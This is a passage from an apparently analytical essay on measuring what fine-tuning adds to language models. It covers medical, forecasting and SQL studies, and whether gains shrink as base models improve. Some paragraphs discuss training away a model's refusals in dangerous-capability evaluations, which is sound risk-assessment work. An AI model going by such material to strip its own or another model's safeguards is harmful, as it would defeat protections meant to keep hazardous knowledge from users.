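3. Fine-tune with more than one method and more than one budget. A single weak recipe understates what fine-tuning can do. If the score is still climbing at the largest budget, a better-funded user would probably get further.

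4. Test both versions on held-out tasks, meaning tasks that played no part in training or in choosing prompts and training runs. A team that trains ten versions and reports whichever did best on the test will overstate the gain, because some of the winner's lead is luck. It should make such choices on a separate validation set. A test that is too easy has the opposite effect, since the untuned model has little room to improve.

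5. Check for leaked test items. If the fine-tuning data contain them, the tuned model can score well from memory and the gain is too large. If the pre-training data contain them, the untuned score is too high and the gain will usually be too small.

6. Put an interval on the paired difference. Both versions answer the same questions, so the calculation should use the difference on each question instead of treating the two scores as unrelated. Without an interval, noise can pass for a gain or a loss.

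The last step can change the conclusion. Suppose a model scores 80% on 500 questions before fine-tuning and 85% after, because fine-tuning corrects 40 wrong answers but spoils 15 right ones. The gain is 25 questions, or 5 points, with a 95% interval from about 2.1 to 7.9. If the team treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions, the interval would run from about 0.3 to 9.7, because that calculation ignores that both versions tend to get the same questions right.

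### Ten medical models against their own bases

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) is the best example of such a comparison. It compares each of ten medical language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to the general model it came from, usually a version of Meta's Llama. The two models in a pair had the same design and size and differed only in the medical training. For most of the medical models, that training was largely continued pretraining on articles from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. Some developers added exam questions, clinical guidelines or conversations.

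Jeong and colleagues searched for the best prompt for each model separately. They generated ten prompt formats at random, wrote one by hand, and paired these 11 formats with ten sets of three worked examples, which gave up to 110 combinations per model for each test. Where a medical model's developers recommended a format, the researchers used it and varied only the examples. They chose the combination that scored highest on validation questions, and only then ran the model on the test questions.

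To account for noise, they randomly resampled each set of test questions 10,000 times and calculated the paired difference in accuracy each time. They counted a win or a loss for the medical model only when the 95% interval excluded zero, and a tie otherwise.

The table gives their results with three examples in the prompt ("3-shot") and after they trained both models in each pair on the task itself.

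| Type of test | Condition | Medical model wins | Tie | Medical model loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 3-shot | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes | 3-shot | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Medical knowledge | After task training | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes | After task training | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

The 12.4% is 11 wins in 89 comparisons. Jeong and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, so about two wins would be expected by chance even if no medical model differed from its base. Results also varied widely between models. BioMistral-7B won 46.2% of its 3-shot comparisons on medical knowledge and lost none, while BioMedGPT-LM-7B lost 92.3%.

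Jeong and colleagues then repeated the analysis with a common shortcut, choosing the best prompt for the medical model and giving the same prompt to its base. In the original analysis, Clinical-Camel-70B won none of its 3-shot comparisons on medical knowledge and lost 36.4% of them. With the shared prompt, it won 54.5% and lost none. On one of these tests, the two models' best prompts differed in little more than their worked examples and whether asterisks or hash marks set off the words "Question" and "Answer".

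Dropping the significance test as well made the medical models look even better. With no examples in the prompt, their overall win rate on medical knowledge rose from 9.0% to 74.2% when the bases used the medical models' prompts and any higher raw score counted as a win. The original developers had often taken such shortcuts. Jeong and colleagues reviewed the nine publications behind the models in their study, including two models that also handle images. Six publications compared the medical model with its base, two partly allowed for sensitivity to prompts, and none tested for statistical significance.

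*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) reports a shorter version of these findings. It covered seven language models and no clinical notes, and its 3-shot totals were 12.1% wins, 49.8% ties and 38.2% losses. These figures are easy to confuse with those from the longer version.

Medical pretraining did not help the models when they were prompted, but it apparently gave them a slightly better starting point for later training. After training on each knowledge test's own training questions, the medical models were on average 1.6 points more accurate than their bases and never did significantly worse (third row of the table).

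Both models in the pair had already been fine-tuned by that stage, so the 1.6 points measure only what the earlier medical training still added, not the total gain from fine-tuning.

### What the ties and losses leave open

Jeong and colleagues suggest that strong general models may already contain much of the medical knowledge that continued pretraining is meant to add. This is plausible because the public datasets used to train general models often include PubMed articles.

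But this finding covers only one kind of training on one kind of text. It doesn't show what the same Llama models could gain from expert-written answers, private records or reinforcement learning. The study also has evidence that other training helped. On clinical notes, the untuned general models did not perform consistently well, but after task training both the general and the medical models did well at every size. The 3-shot results alone don't show that improvement.

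A loss is even weaker evidence against headroom, because a user can discard a training run that made the model worse. For estimating headroom, the 38.2% of comparisons that the medical models lost are failed attempts.

Many of the ties are also too imprecise to rule out a useful gain. Nine of the 13 knowledge tests have between 100 and 310 questions. If the two models differ in correctness on 20 questions of a 100-question test, the 95% interval extends almost 9 points either side of the measured difference, so a tie is compatible with no gain or with a gain of several points.

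Jeong and colleagues name two further limits. They tested only questions with a fixed set of answers, so medical training might still have improved longer written advice. For the task training, they mostly used LoRA, which saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones. Updating all the weights sometimes works better.

### Forecasting: from 38.6 to 45.8

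A March 2026 forecasting study used a different kind of training, reinforcement learning, and got a clear gain. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* is a guest post by Scott Jeen and Matthew Aitchison of Mantic, which builds AI forecasting systems. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and tested it on questions from a 2025 tournament for AI forecasters run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. Fine-tuning raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8.

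The training data were about 10,000 yes-or-no questions of the form "Will [event] occur before [date]?" The model received more reward when it gave a higher probability to the outcome that occurred. No expert had to write the answers, because they could be taken from later news. In *Outcome-based reinforcement learning to predict the future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) had already trained a 14-billion-parameter model in a similar way on prediction-market questions and news headlines.

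A good reward for this purpose encourages honest probabilities. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a published recipe for this kind of training, uses a reward based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). If the reward is one minus that difference and an event has a 30% chance of happening, a forecast of 30% averages 0.79 and a forecast of 0% averages 0.70, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating its confidence.

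In Mantic's system, search agents first research the question, and the information they collect goes into the prompt of the model that makes the prediction. Jeen and Aitchison found that supplying this context increased the gain from fine-tuning. In the MedMeta comparison, however, source documents removed most of the medical specialist's lead. Extra information can therefore raise or lower the measured gain, so an evaluator should test the base and fine-tuned versions with the documents and tools that a real user would have.

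On the Metaculus scale, a constant forecast of 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Fine-tuning raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 38.6 to 45.8. Because the scale is logarithmic, this means the typical probability given to the actual outcome rose from about 65% to about 69%. Someone who knew nothing about the events and answered 18.8% to every question, the share of comparable questions that had resolved "yes" in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3. The untuned model scored 16.3 points above that level and the tuned model scored 23.5 points above it.

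Comparing the tuned model with its base shows that fine-tuning lifted a much weaker model to the level of the best general models, or marginally above it. A leaderboard would show only a near tie, from which a reader could easily conclude that fine-tuning had achieved little. The tuned model also made different mistakes from the general models. It and Grok 4 contributed the most to the best-performing combination of several models' forecasts.

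Forecasting tests are especially vulnerable to leaks, because a model's training data may include later news that reports the outcome. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b's pre-training knowledge ends in June 2024, and the test questions come from the second quarter of 2025, so pre-training can't have revealed the answers. The fine-tuning data and the search results also need to be checked for leaks. *Curating the Future*, another study of training for forecasting, used an offline collection of news articles to keep future information out of both training and testing.

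Most of the events in these questions don't happen, so fine-tuning on thousands of outcomes may improve a model's score just by teaching it to lower its probabilities across the board. In any study of this kind, an evaluator could test this by telling the untuned model how often such questions resolve "yes" and measuring how much of the gap with the tuned model closes. Any improvement that a sentence in the prompt can reproduce should count toward the untuned model's score.

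### Database queries: one base and two training sets

ReViSQL-K2.6, the model mentioned earlier that writes database queries in SQL, has also been compared with its base model. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu and Choi (2026) started from Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its query returned the same result as a reference query.

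Zhu and Choi's team had SQL experts check about 2,500 problems from BIRD Train, the usual training set for this task. They found errors in 61% of the problems, and more than half of the reference queries were wrong. The team corrected the errors, with a second expert verifying each correction, and trained on the corrected problems.

Zhu and Choi tested on two expert-verified versions of the same 498 problems. One corrects only the reference queries and keeps the original, sometimes ambiguous questions, while the other corrects the questions too. The scores in the first three rows below are calculated from the differences the paper reports, so they may be off by about 0.1.

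| Version of Kimi-K2.6 | Original questions, % | Corrected questions, % |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Trained on uncorrected data | 74.4 | 80.0 |
| Trained on verified data | 88.6 | 90.0 |
| Trained on verified data, with an improved reward | 91.4 | 93.8 |

Training on the uncorrected set made the model worse by 7.0 and 5.0 points, even though that set had 3.8 times as many problems as the verified one. Training on the verified set improved the model by 7.2 and 5.0 points. A team that had tried only the standard data would have reported that fine-tuning makes this model worse, although the same base could gain at least 10 points on the original questions with the improved reward.

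The damage came from learning the mistakes in the data. In SQL, the keyword DISTINCT removes duplicates, and many of the faulty reference queries left it out. A model that Zhu and Choi trained on the uncorrected data used DISTINCT correctly in only 5 of the 30 problems that needed it. *Curating the Future* reports a similar result for forecasting: training directly on automatically generated questions lowered performance, while training on carefully selected ones raised it. Fine-tuning on poor data can easily show no gain, or even a loss, on a base model with plenty of room to improve.

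The improved reward addressed two faults in the usual one. First, a wrong query can return the right result by luck, for instance when every customer in a small database has ordered a single item. Zhu and Choi ran a program that tests whether two queries are equivalent, and it rejected 32.8% of the queries that had earned a reward, so they reduced the reward for such queries. Second, the model had tended to ignore the background notes that come with each problem, so they penalised it for failing to work through them.

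The measured gain may be too large for two reasons. Zhu and Choi ran the untuned Kimi-K2.6 with the prompts they had written for the tuned version. Jeong and colleagues' experiment with shared prompts suggests that this could inflate the difference, though nobody knows by how much here. The tests also score a query by its result, so some wrong queries probably pass because they happen to return the right answer. This can raise every version's score, but it may help most where training has rewarded such queries.

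Zhu and Choi calculated intervals only for comparing each system with the human score of 92.96%. A rough interval for the full 10-point gain, treating the two scores as independent, runs from about 6 to 14 points, so the gain is very unlikely to be noise. The last 2.8 points, from the improved reward, are less certain because they amount to 14 problems out of 498. The 95% interval for that step would include zero if there were more than about 50 problems that one trained version got right and the other got wrong.

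Zhu and Choi also trained a second base, Qwen3-235B. Their headline improvement for it, 11 to 16 points across several tests, is the difference between training on verified data and training on uncorrected data. Both versions are fine-tuned, so this doesn't measure the gain over the untuned Qwen3. If the uncorrected data made Qwen3 worse, as it did Kimi-K2.6, the gain over the untuned model would be smaller.

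### Telling elicitation from new ability

An evaluator can separate elicited abilities from newly learned ones, to some extent, with additional tests on the untuned model.

The easiest way to check how much of a gain comes from fixing refusals and unusable answers is to count them before training. In the Thinking Machines forecasting recipe, untuned Qwen3.8-27B already gave a valid forecast 99.8% of the time, and its average reward was 0.7998. Since the reward can't exceed 1, fixing the remaining 0.2% of answers could add at most 0.002. After 16 training steps the reward had risen by about 0.01, to 0.81, so most of the improvement must have come from better forecasts.

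In other cases, format explains much of the result. Jeong and colleagues reran their tests with the models restricted to outputting only the letter of an answer. On clinical notes with no examples in the prompt, BioMedGPT-LM-7B went from losing every comparison with its base to winning half of them. Its earlier losses evidently reflected its trouble producing an answer more than its medical knowledge.

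Another check is to let the untuned model try each problem many times. If it sometimes writes a correct query or program, fine-tuning may only have made a rare success more common. This check works poorly on multiple-choice tests, where random guessing among four options picks the right answer at least once in 16 attempts about 99% of the time. It also can't prove that the model lacks an ability, because the model might succeed on the next attempt or with a better prompt.

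An evaluator can fine-tune two copies of the base model, one lightly on examples from outside the field that teach it to answer fully and in the right format, and the other on the field's own data. The first copy's improvement is mostly elicitation. Any further improvement in the second is more likely to reflect new knowledge or skill, especially if that copy can answer questions about facts that appeared after the base model's pre-training ended.

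For the database task, a useful test would be to give the untuned model the checklist that the experts used to correct the data. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Putting Task Expertise into RL* that models see plenty of SQL in pre-training and struggle mainly with ambiguous questions and the peculiarities of each database. The roughly 2,100 training problems are therefore unlikely to have taught Kimi-K2.6 SQL, but they may have taught it how to treat ties, duplicates and missing values, which are all on the checklist. If the untuned model did nearly as well as the tuned one with the checklist in its prompt, most of the gain would be elicitation, and the headroom would be smaller than the measured gain.

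Fine-tuning seems to both strengthen patterns a model already has and add new ones. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) compared medical models with their bases and found that fine-tuning had changed only a small part of each model's internal representations. It mainly strengthened existing patterns in the attention heads, which move information between words, and mainly added new ones in the layers between them, which do much of the information retrieval.

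Tanwar and colleagues also removed these changes to see what the models lost. A medical model built on raw Llama 3 fell from an average of 72.4% to 25.3% across ten tests. On one multiple-choice test it dropped to 9.4%, well below chance, so it was probably failing to produce usable answers. A medical model built on a version of Phi-3.5 that already followed instructions fell only from 79.3% to 78.9%. Much of the Llama model's apparent medical skill may therefore have been the ability to follow instructions.

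A risk assessment has to count both the removal of refusals and what the model learns from specialist data, since a user who fine-tunes a model gets the combined effect. Testing the two separately can miss a danger. If an evaluator trains away a model's refusals but supplies no specialist data, the test won't show what the model could learn from that data. If the evaluator supplies the data but leaves the refusals in place, the model may learn a good deal and still refuse to use it in the test. At least one serious attempt should therefore combine the two.

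The split still helps show who could achieve the gain. Removing refusals or fixing an answer format may take only a small set of examples, whereas adding new knowledge requires someone to find or create the right training material. The stated budget should reflect that difference.

Measuring what fine-tuning adds matters especially when developers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. OpenAI filtered harmful content from gpt-oss-120b's pre-training data, with a focus on hazardous biosecurity knowledge, and fine-tuned the model adversarially before release to see what an attacker might achieve. Training such a model on biology may fill gaps in its knowledge as well as remove its refusals. A test that only removed the refusals would miss whatever the biology data added.

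## Testing whether the gain shrinks as base models improve

The best case for the inference rests on a claim about change: as base models improve, fine-tuning adds less to them. A gain on a single base can't confirm or refute that, however carefully a team measures it. The team has to take the measurement on both an older base, B0, and a newer one, B1, with the same fine-tuning data, method and budget. If p0 and p1 are the untuned scores and f0 and f1 the tuned ones, the change in the measured gain is

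D = (f1 − p1) − (f0 − p0)

If D is negative, fine-tuning added less to the newer base. D is noisier than either gain. In the earlier example, a 5-point gain on 500 questions had a 95% interval of about 2.9 points on each side. If both gains are that uncertain and their errors are independent, the interval for D extends about 4.1 points on each side, so the team might well miss a drop in the gain from 5 points to 1.5. Halving the interval takes about 2,000 questions.

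The two base models should also be at the same stage of development, because a raw pre-trained model gains from almost any training on questions and answers. Each needs its own training settings as well as its own best prompt, since a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) that suits one model can damage another. The test should specify whether the training budget is a number of examples or a sum of money. A thousand dollars buys fewer training steps on a larger model, so a gain that holds steady for a fixed number of examples may shrink for a fixed sum.

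One dataset isn't enough either. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that fine-tuning the same base on different reasoning datasets can produce substantially different scores, so a comparison between models may depend on which dataset the experimenter picked. If the dataset is public, the newer base may also have been trained on it already. That is a valid cause of a smaller gain if the question is how much fine-tuning on public data still adds, but testing the value of private data, such as a laboratory's own protocols, requires material that neither base has seen.

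### Why size is a poor stand-in for generation

Companies often release a generation of open models in several sizes. Fine-tuning a small and a large one on the same data tests something different from fine-tuning an older and a newer model. Models of one generation have usually been trained on much the same text and gone through similar post-training, the instruction and feedback training that follows pre-training. The larger one differs mainly in how much it can learn. A new generation usually brings different text, more of it per parameter, and a new post-training recipe. If gains shrink because developers have already trained their models on the field or the form of the test, comparing sizes may not reveal it.

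Model size is also a poor measure of strength across generations. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, report that Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters. Pre-training the two models took similar amounts of computing power.

### How the scale of measurement can decide the answer

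Suppose fine-tuning raises the old base model's accuracy from 40% to 60% and the new one's from 85% to 92%. The gain has shrunk if it is measured in percentage points, from 20 to 7, but it has grown if it is measured as the share of errors removed, from about 33% to 47%.

| Way of counting | Old base, 40 to 60 | New base, 85 to 92 | Gain on the new base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 | 7 | Smaller |
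| Increase relative to the untuned score | 50% | 8% | Smaller |
| Share of errors removed | 33% | 47% | Larger |
| Log-odds | 0.81 | 0.71 | Slightly smaller |
| Chance of finishing a ten-step job | 0.6 points | 23.7 points | Much larger |

The log-odds of a score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. At 60% the ratio is 1.5 and the log-odds is 0.41. At 40% the log-odds is −0.41, so a rise from 40% to 60% is a gain of 0.81. This scale has no maximum, so it doesn't compress improvements near 100% the way percentage points do.

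The last row assumes a job with ten independent steps that must all succeed, each with a chance of success equal to the test score. Fine-tuning raises the old base's chance of finishing the job from about 0.01% to 0.6%, and the new base's from 19.7% to 43.4%. In percentage points, the new base's gain is about a third of the old base's on the test but about 40 times as large on the job. Real steps are not independent, and a person can repair some failures, but many of the tasks that worry evaluators are long chains of steps.

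The right scale depends on the purpose. A company that pays for each mistake will care about the share of errors removed. An inability argument depends on whether f1 crosses the threshold, and the size of the gain matters only for predicting that. If a team publishes all four scores instead of a single percentage improvement, readers can convert them to whichever scale they need.

A test's maximum achievable score can also distort the measured gain, and that maximum may be below 100%. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, a model with perfect knowledge scores about 95%, so a base model that scores 85% can gain only about 10 points. Scores on popular tests tend to approach the maximum as models improve, so gains measured on the same test will eventually shrink regardless of how much fine-tuning can improve a model.

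A harder test removes the ceiling for the new base but may push the old base's score down to chance. On a test with four options, chance is 25%, and a base that scores 25% may have none of the relevant knowledge or may have a good deal that its answers don't show. The test therefore needs enough hard questions to keep f1 well below the maximum and enough easy ones to lift p0 above chance. Reporting the gain separately for easy and hard questions will show whether a ceiling produced the result.

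### Why gains might shrink

The most obvious reason the gain would shrink is that pre-training increasingly covers the specialist field. *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, a paper by DatologyAI, gives some controlled evidence. Models that had seen the specialist data during pre-training began fine-tuning with a lower loss in the field (loss measures how badly a model predicts text) and needed smaller updates. Fine-tuning apparently added less to these models, even though they finished with a loss 0.8% to 2.0% lower than models that saw the data only in fine-tuning.

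In another experiment, the company's researchers varied the share of Japanese text in small models' pre-training data, then fine-tuned the models to translate from English to Japanese. As that share fell from 10% to 0.1%, the advantage of including translation data in pre-training rose from about 2% to about 5%. The room for fine-tuning to improve a new generation of models should therefore shrink mainly in fields that developers have begun to cover in pre-training.

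A developer's own post-training can also make the easy gains from elicitation before anyone else fine-tunes the model. Once a model follows instructions, answers in the requested form and reasons before it answers, an outside fine-tuner can no longer raise its score by teaching it to do those things. This applies most strongly to familiar types of test, and less to private tasks with unusual rules.

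Training on a fixed set of examples may also bring every model to roughly the same level. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) reports on three 7-billion-parameter code models from different families, all trained on the same 100,000 examples. On a test of invented code, their similarity to the correct answer ranged from about 0.41 to 0.66 before training and from about 0.80 to 0.85 after, so the spread between models shrank from 0.25 to 0.05. Part of the improvement came from learning when to stop. The untuned models wrote too much, and cutting their output to the right length closed some of the gap in exact matches between them and the tuned models.

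If training data determines the final score, a better base model must gain less from the same data, though better data could still raise both models' scores. But models trained on the same data don't always reach the same score. *Towards Better Understanding Table Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports scores for three base models after training on the same examples about tables. On one test, OLMo scored 26.7, Mistral 32.3 and Phi 37.7. Phi was also the strongest of the three on general tests.

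### Why gains might grow

A stronger base model may need fewer examples to learn the same thing, in which case a fixed number of examples would improve it more. The evidence for this is mixed. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on two specialist datasets. Increasing the examples from 5,000 to 15,000 cut the loss by about 20% on a leasing dataset and about 8% on a security one, and these percentages were almost the same at all three sizes. The larger models started from a lower loss, so their absolute improvement was a little smaller. This is evidence against larger models improving more with each extra example, at least across a narrow range of sizes in one generation.

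*Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) has evidence against the gain shrinking. Its method takes the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights of one version of a model and adds them to another version, with no further training. On the first three of five versions, this improved the model but fell well short of fine-tuning it directly. On the fourth, the gap narrowed to 2.8%. The fifth reached 77.1% with changes borrowed from the fourth, 1.6 points better than with direct fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that a model can make good use of borrowed changes only once it is strong enough. They also found that the method works best between versions with similar weights, so similarity may explain part of the result. If earlier fine-tuning can be reused on a newer base model, the same budget goes further.

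Reinforcement learning gives a different reason. Many methods have a model try each problem several times, then strengthen what it did in the attempts that earned more than the group's average reward. *Enhancing Fitness Intelligence through Domain-Specific LLM Post-Training* (Zhao, Yang and Jiang, 2026) describes a typical setup with 16 attempts per prompt. Its method leaves out prompts on which every attempt earns the same reward, because no attempt is then better than the others.

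If a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a group of 16 attempts will include a success only 1.6% of the time. If a better base model solves it once in 20 tries, the figure is 56%, so training has something to reinforce about 35 times as often. But a base model that fails only once in 1,000 tries will produce a failure in just 1.6% of groups, which again leaves almost nothing to learn.

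So with this kind of training, the gain should first grow and later shrink as base models improve. Inability arguments concern tasks at which the untuned model mostly fails. On those tasks, a better base model may well gain more from reinforcement learning than its predecessor did, even while gains on familiar tests shrink.

### Fifty-six models from before and after November 2023

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran something close to the full design on a large scale. They divided 56 pre-trained models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, into those from before November 2023 and those from after. Around that date, developers' reports began to mention practices such as mixing instruction data into pre-training. Moving the cutoff by a few months did not change the findings.

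The researchers tested each model on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Then they fine-tuned every model on the same data and tested it again. For MMLU, the data were about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 maths problems. To compare models of different sizes, they fitted a curve of accuracy against pre-training compute and estimated how much more accurate the newer models were than the older ones at equal compute.

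| Test | Newer models' lead before fine-tuning, points | Gap after fine-tuning, points |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |

The remaining gaps were not statistically significant. Since the tuned scores were about equal, the identity introduced earlier implies that the gain was smaller for the newer models by almost their entire original lead, or about 6.8 points on MMLU and 18.6 on GSM8K. This is a real case of fine-tuning adding less to newer base models, on two of the most widely used tests of the period. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also checked that their training settings had not favoured the older models.

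The researchers attribute the newer models' lead to developers increasingly preparing models for the kind of task in the tests, though not necessarily by showing them the test questions. To check this, they fine-tuned some of the older models for one pass through the data and compared them with untouched copies. The fine-tuned models led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the newer generation's lead. Fine-tuning both groups after that removed the difference.

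The newer models' lead depended largely on the question format. On two other tests, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, they had almost no lead when the researchers took the answer text each model rated most likely as its answer. When the researchers listed the same answers as lettered options, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. On MMLU, switching away from lettered options reduced the lead from 6.8 points to 0.8. At equal compute, the newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not clearly have more knowledge.

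This complicates the case that headroom is shrinking, because headroom is measured from a base model's best score without fine-tuning. Many of the older models would probably have scored higher without any training if their answers had been read off differently. Some of their gain from fine-tuning therefore came from correcting for a poor test format, so headroom on MMLU may have shrunk by less than 6.8 points.

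For dangerous capabilities, whether the gain shrinks depends on the test. Fine-tuning on the MMLU training questions, which came from other subjects and sources, also closed the gap on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, so practice with the format evidently carries over between subjects. A multiple-choice test about hazardous biology could therefore show a smaller gain on a new base model simply because the developer had already taught the model to answer multiple-choice questions. A test of open-ended laboratory planning might show no such decline, particularly if the developer had removed hazardous material from the training data.

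The smaller gains did not lower scores after fine-tuning. These scores rose steadily with pre-training compute in both groups, and compute explained almost all the variation. A newer model trained with more compute should therefore score higher after fine-tuning, even if it gains less. Developers of newer models also tend to train small models on far more text than older guidelines recommended. At equal compute, these models did about as well after fine-tuning as the older, larger ones, so the extra text does not seem to have made them harder to adapt.

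The newest models in this comparison are from about 2024, and its main results concern pre-trained models and supervised training on example answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report similar findings for 36 instruction and chat models, and say the problem extends to five harder tests, including graduate-level science questions. These results don't measure how a 2026 model responds to a well-funded reinforcement learning run.

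In a broader follow-up using the same idea, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 models on each of 24 tests, including models from the Qwen 1.5, 2 and 2.5 generations. The average agreement between the model rankings on two different tests rose from 0.52 before fine-tuning to 0.76 after, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. An untuned model's rank on one test is therefore an unreliable guide to which base model to fine-tune for another.

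For raw pre-trained models, accuracy at predicting new text from 2025 before any fine-tuning was a better guide to how they ranked afterward. Rankings on this measure had an average agreement of 0.78 with the rankings after fine-tuning, compared with only 0.51 for instruction-tuned models. An evaluator choosing which of several raw models to fine-tune first could use this measure as a first check that takes little compute.

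The study is less suited to testing whether gains vanish, because Zhang and colleagues left out six tests that showed anomalies during fine-tuning, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models. Leaving them out is sensible for comparing rankings, but it removes some of the cases in which fine-tuning added nothing.

### Three generations of Qwen

*FineScope* (2025) includes a small experiment across true generations of one model family. The FineScope method removes some of a model's weights and fine-tunes it on selected data. The researchers applied it to Qwen 2, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested the results on three areas of mathematics. The table shows averages across the three areas.

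| Base | Tuned on general instructions (Alpaca), % | Tuned with FineScope, % | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.7 | 11.4 | 4.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.5 | 12.9 | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.8 | 14.8 | 2.0 |

The advantage of the selected data fell by more than half between Qwen 2 and Qwen 3. No score was above 18%, so a ceiling effect can't explain the drop, and the share of errors removed also fell. The newest model still finished highest in all three areas because its starting score had risen by more than the gain had fallen.

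The baseline in this comparison is a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, whereas measuring headroom requires the untuned base model. The difference in scores therefore shows what selected mathematical data added beyond general instruction training, and leaves out whatever Alpaca had already elicited. The gains were also uneven across generations. In pre-algebra, Qwen 2 gained 2.4 points, Qwen 2.5 gained 5.3 and Qwen 3 gained 2.3.

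Which model gains most from fine-tuning can depend on the measure. *Benchmarking Linguistic Adaptation in Comparable-Sized LLMs* (2026) compares Mistral-7B-v0.1 (2023), Llama-3.1-8B (2024) and Qwen3-8B (2025) after fine-tuning each with the same recipe on Nepali written in Latin letters. Llama had the largest fall in perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, from about 52.8 to 3.0. All three models finished between 2.8 and 3.0, so the one that started worst was bound to improve most. But Qwen3 gained more than Llama on ROUGE, which counts the overlap in wording with a reference answer. On the simplest version of ROUGE, Qwen3 gained 0.23 and Llama gained 0.20.

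The researchers attribute Qwen3's larger gain in wording to its better coverage of many languages in pre-training. If they are right, this coverage helped the model learn from the new examples instead of making them redundant. But the three models come from different companies, so they differ in many ways besides age.

Records of community fine-tuning are even harder to interpret. *Is Open Source the Future of AI?* (2025) tracks how much community fine-tunes improved on their base models' average test scores. Llama 1 and Mistral 7B improved by the largest percentages, and the later Phi 3 improved very little. The researchers suggest that Microsoft may already have extracted most of what Phi 3 could do, but they also note that the model may have appealed less to the community. Popular models attract more fine-tuning attempts, which usually increases the largest gain anyone achieves.

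### Med42 on two generations of Llama

The medical comparison by Jeong and colleagues, described earlier, includes two 70-billion-parameter versions of Med42 that look ideal for testing whether the gain shrinks. Med42's developers built the first from Llama-2-70B and the later one from Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The table shows how often each version did significantly better or worse than its own base model on tests about clinical notes.

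| Condition | Med42-v1-70B, from Llama 2: wins / ties / losses, % | Med42-v2-70B, from Llama 3: wins / ties / losses, % |
|---|---|---|
| No examples in the prompt | 75.0 / 25.0 / 0 | 12.5 / 62.5 / 25.0 |
| Three examples | 66.7 / 33.3 / 0 | 0 / 33.3 / 66.7 |
| After training both models on the task | 0 / 100 / 0 | 37.5 / 62.5 / 0 |

In the first row, medical training helped on six of eight tests with the older base and on only one with the newer. But Meta had not trained the older base, Llama-2-70B, to follow instructions, whereas the newer base could already follow them. Jeong and colleagues caution that this may exaggerate the improvement over Llama 2, because the untuned model may not reliably give a suitable answer without examples.

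Two other medical models from Llama-2-70B support that caution. With no examples in the prompt, Clinical-Camel-70B, whose training included conversations, won 87.5% of its comparisons and lost none. Meditron-70B, trained on medical articles and guidelines, won none and lost 75%. Since both had the same base, the difference came from the training. With three examples in the prompt, which also show an untuned model how to answer, Clinical-Camel won none and lost two of three tests.

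Med42-v1 kept its advantage on two of those three tests, so format probably doesn't explain all of its gain. The order reverses in the last row of the table, where both members of each pair had trained on the task itself. The older Med42 no longer beat its base on any test, while the newer one beat its base on three of eight. That row measures only what the earlier medical training still added, which was more with the newer base.

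The developers also added 120,000 medical instructions between versions, among other changes to the data. The two versions so differ in base generation, instruction training and medical data, and the results can't separate their effects. A fairer test would apply the second version's recipe to Llama-2-70B-Chat, which Meta had trained for conversation, and compare the gain with that on Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

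Another result in the same study suggests that the gain shrinks as base models improve. On tests of medical knowledge, after task training, the two models built on Llama 3 beat their bases on 50% and 25% of the tests. Of the five models built on older bases, three beat theirs on 75% of the tests, one on 50% and one on none. But most models were given only four of these tests, so each test accounts for 25 percentage points, and the developers of the two Llama 3 models did not disclose their training data.

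### What comparisons of sizes add

In *LLM-as-Jev* (October 2026), Li and Wagle fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3.5-4B to choose from lists of options. On Banking77, which asks a model to sort customers' messages into 77 categories, fine-tuning raised the smaller model's accuracy from 22.2% to 60.5% and the larger model's from 69.0% to 75.2%. The larger model gained less by most measures: 6.2 percentage points against 38.3, 20% of errors removed against 49%, and 0.31 in log-odds against 1.68. But if results on different messages are independent, its chance of sorting ten in a row correctly rose more, by about 3.3 points against 0.7. The fine-tuned smaller model was still less accurate than the untuned larger one.

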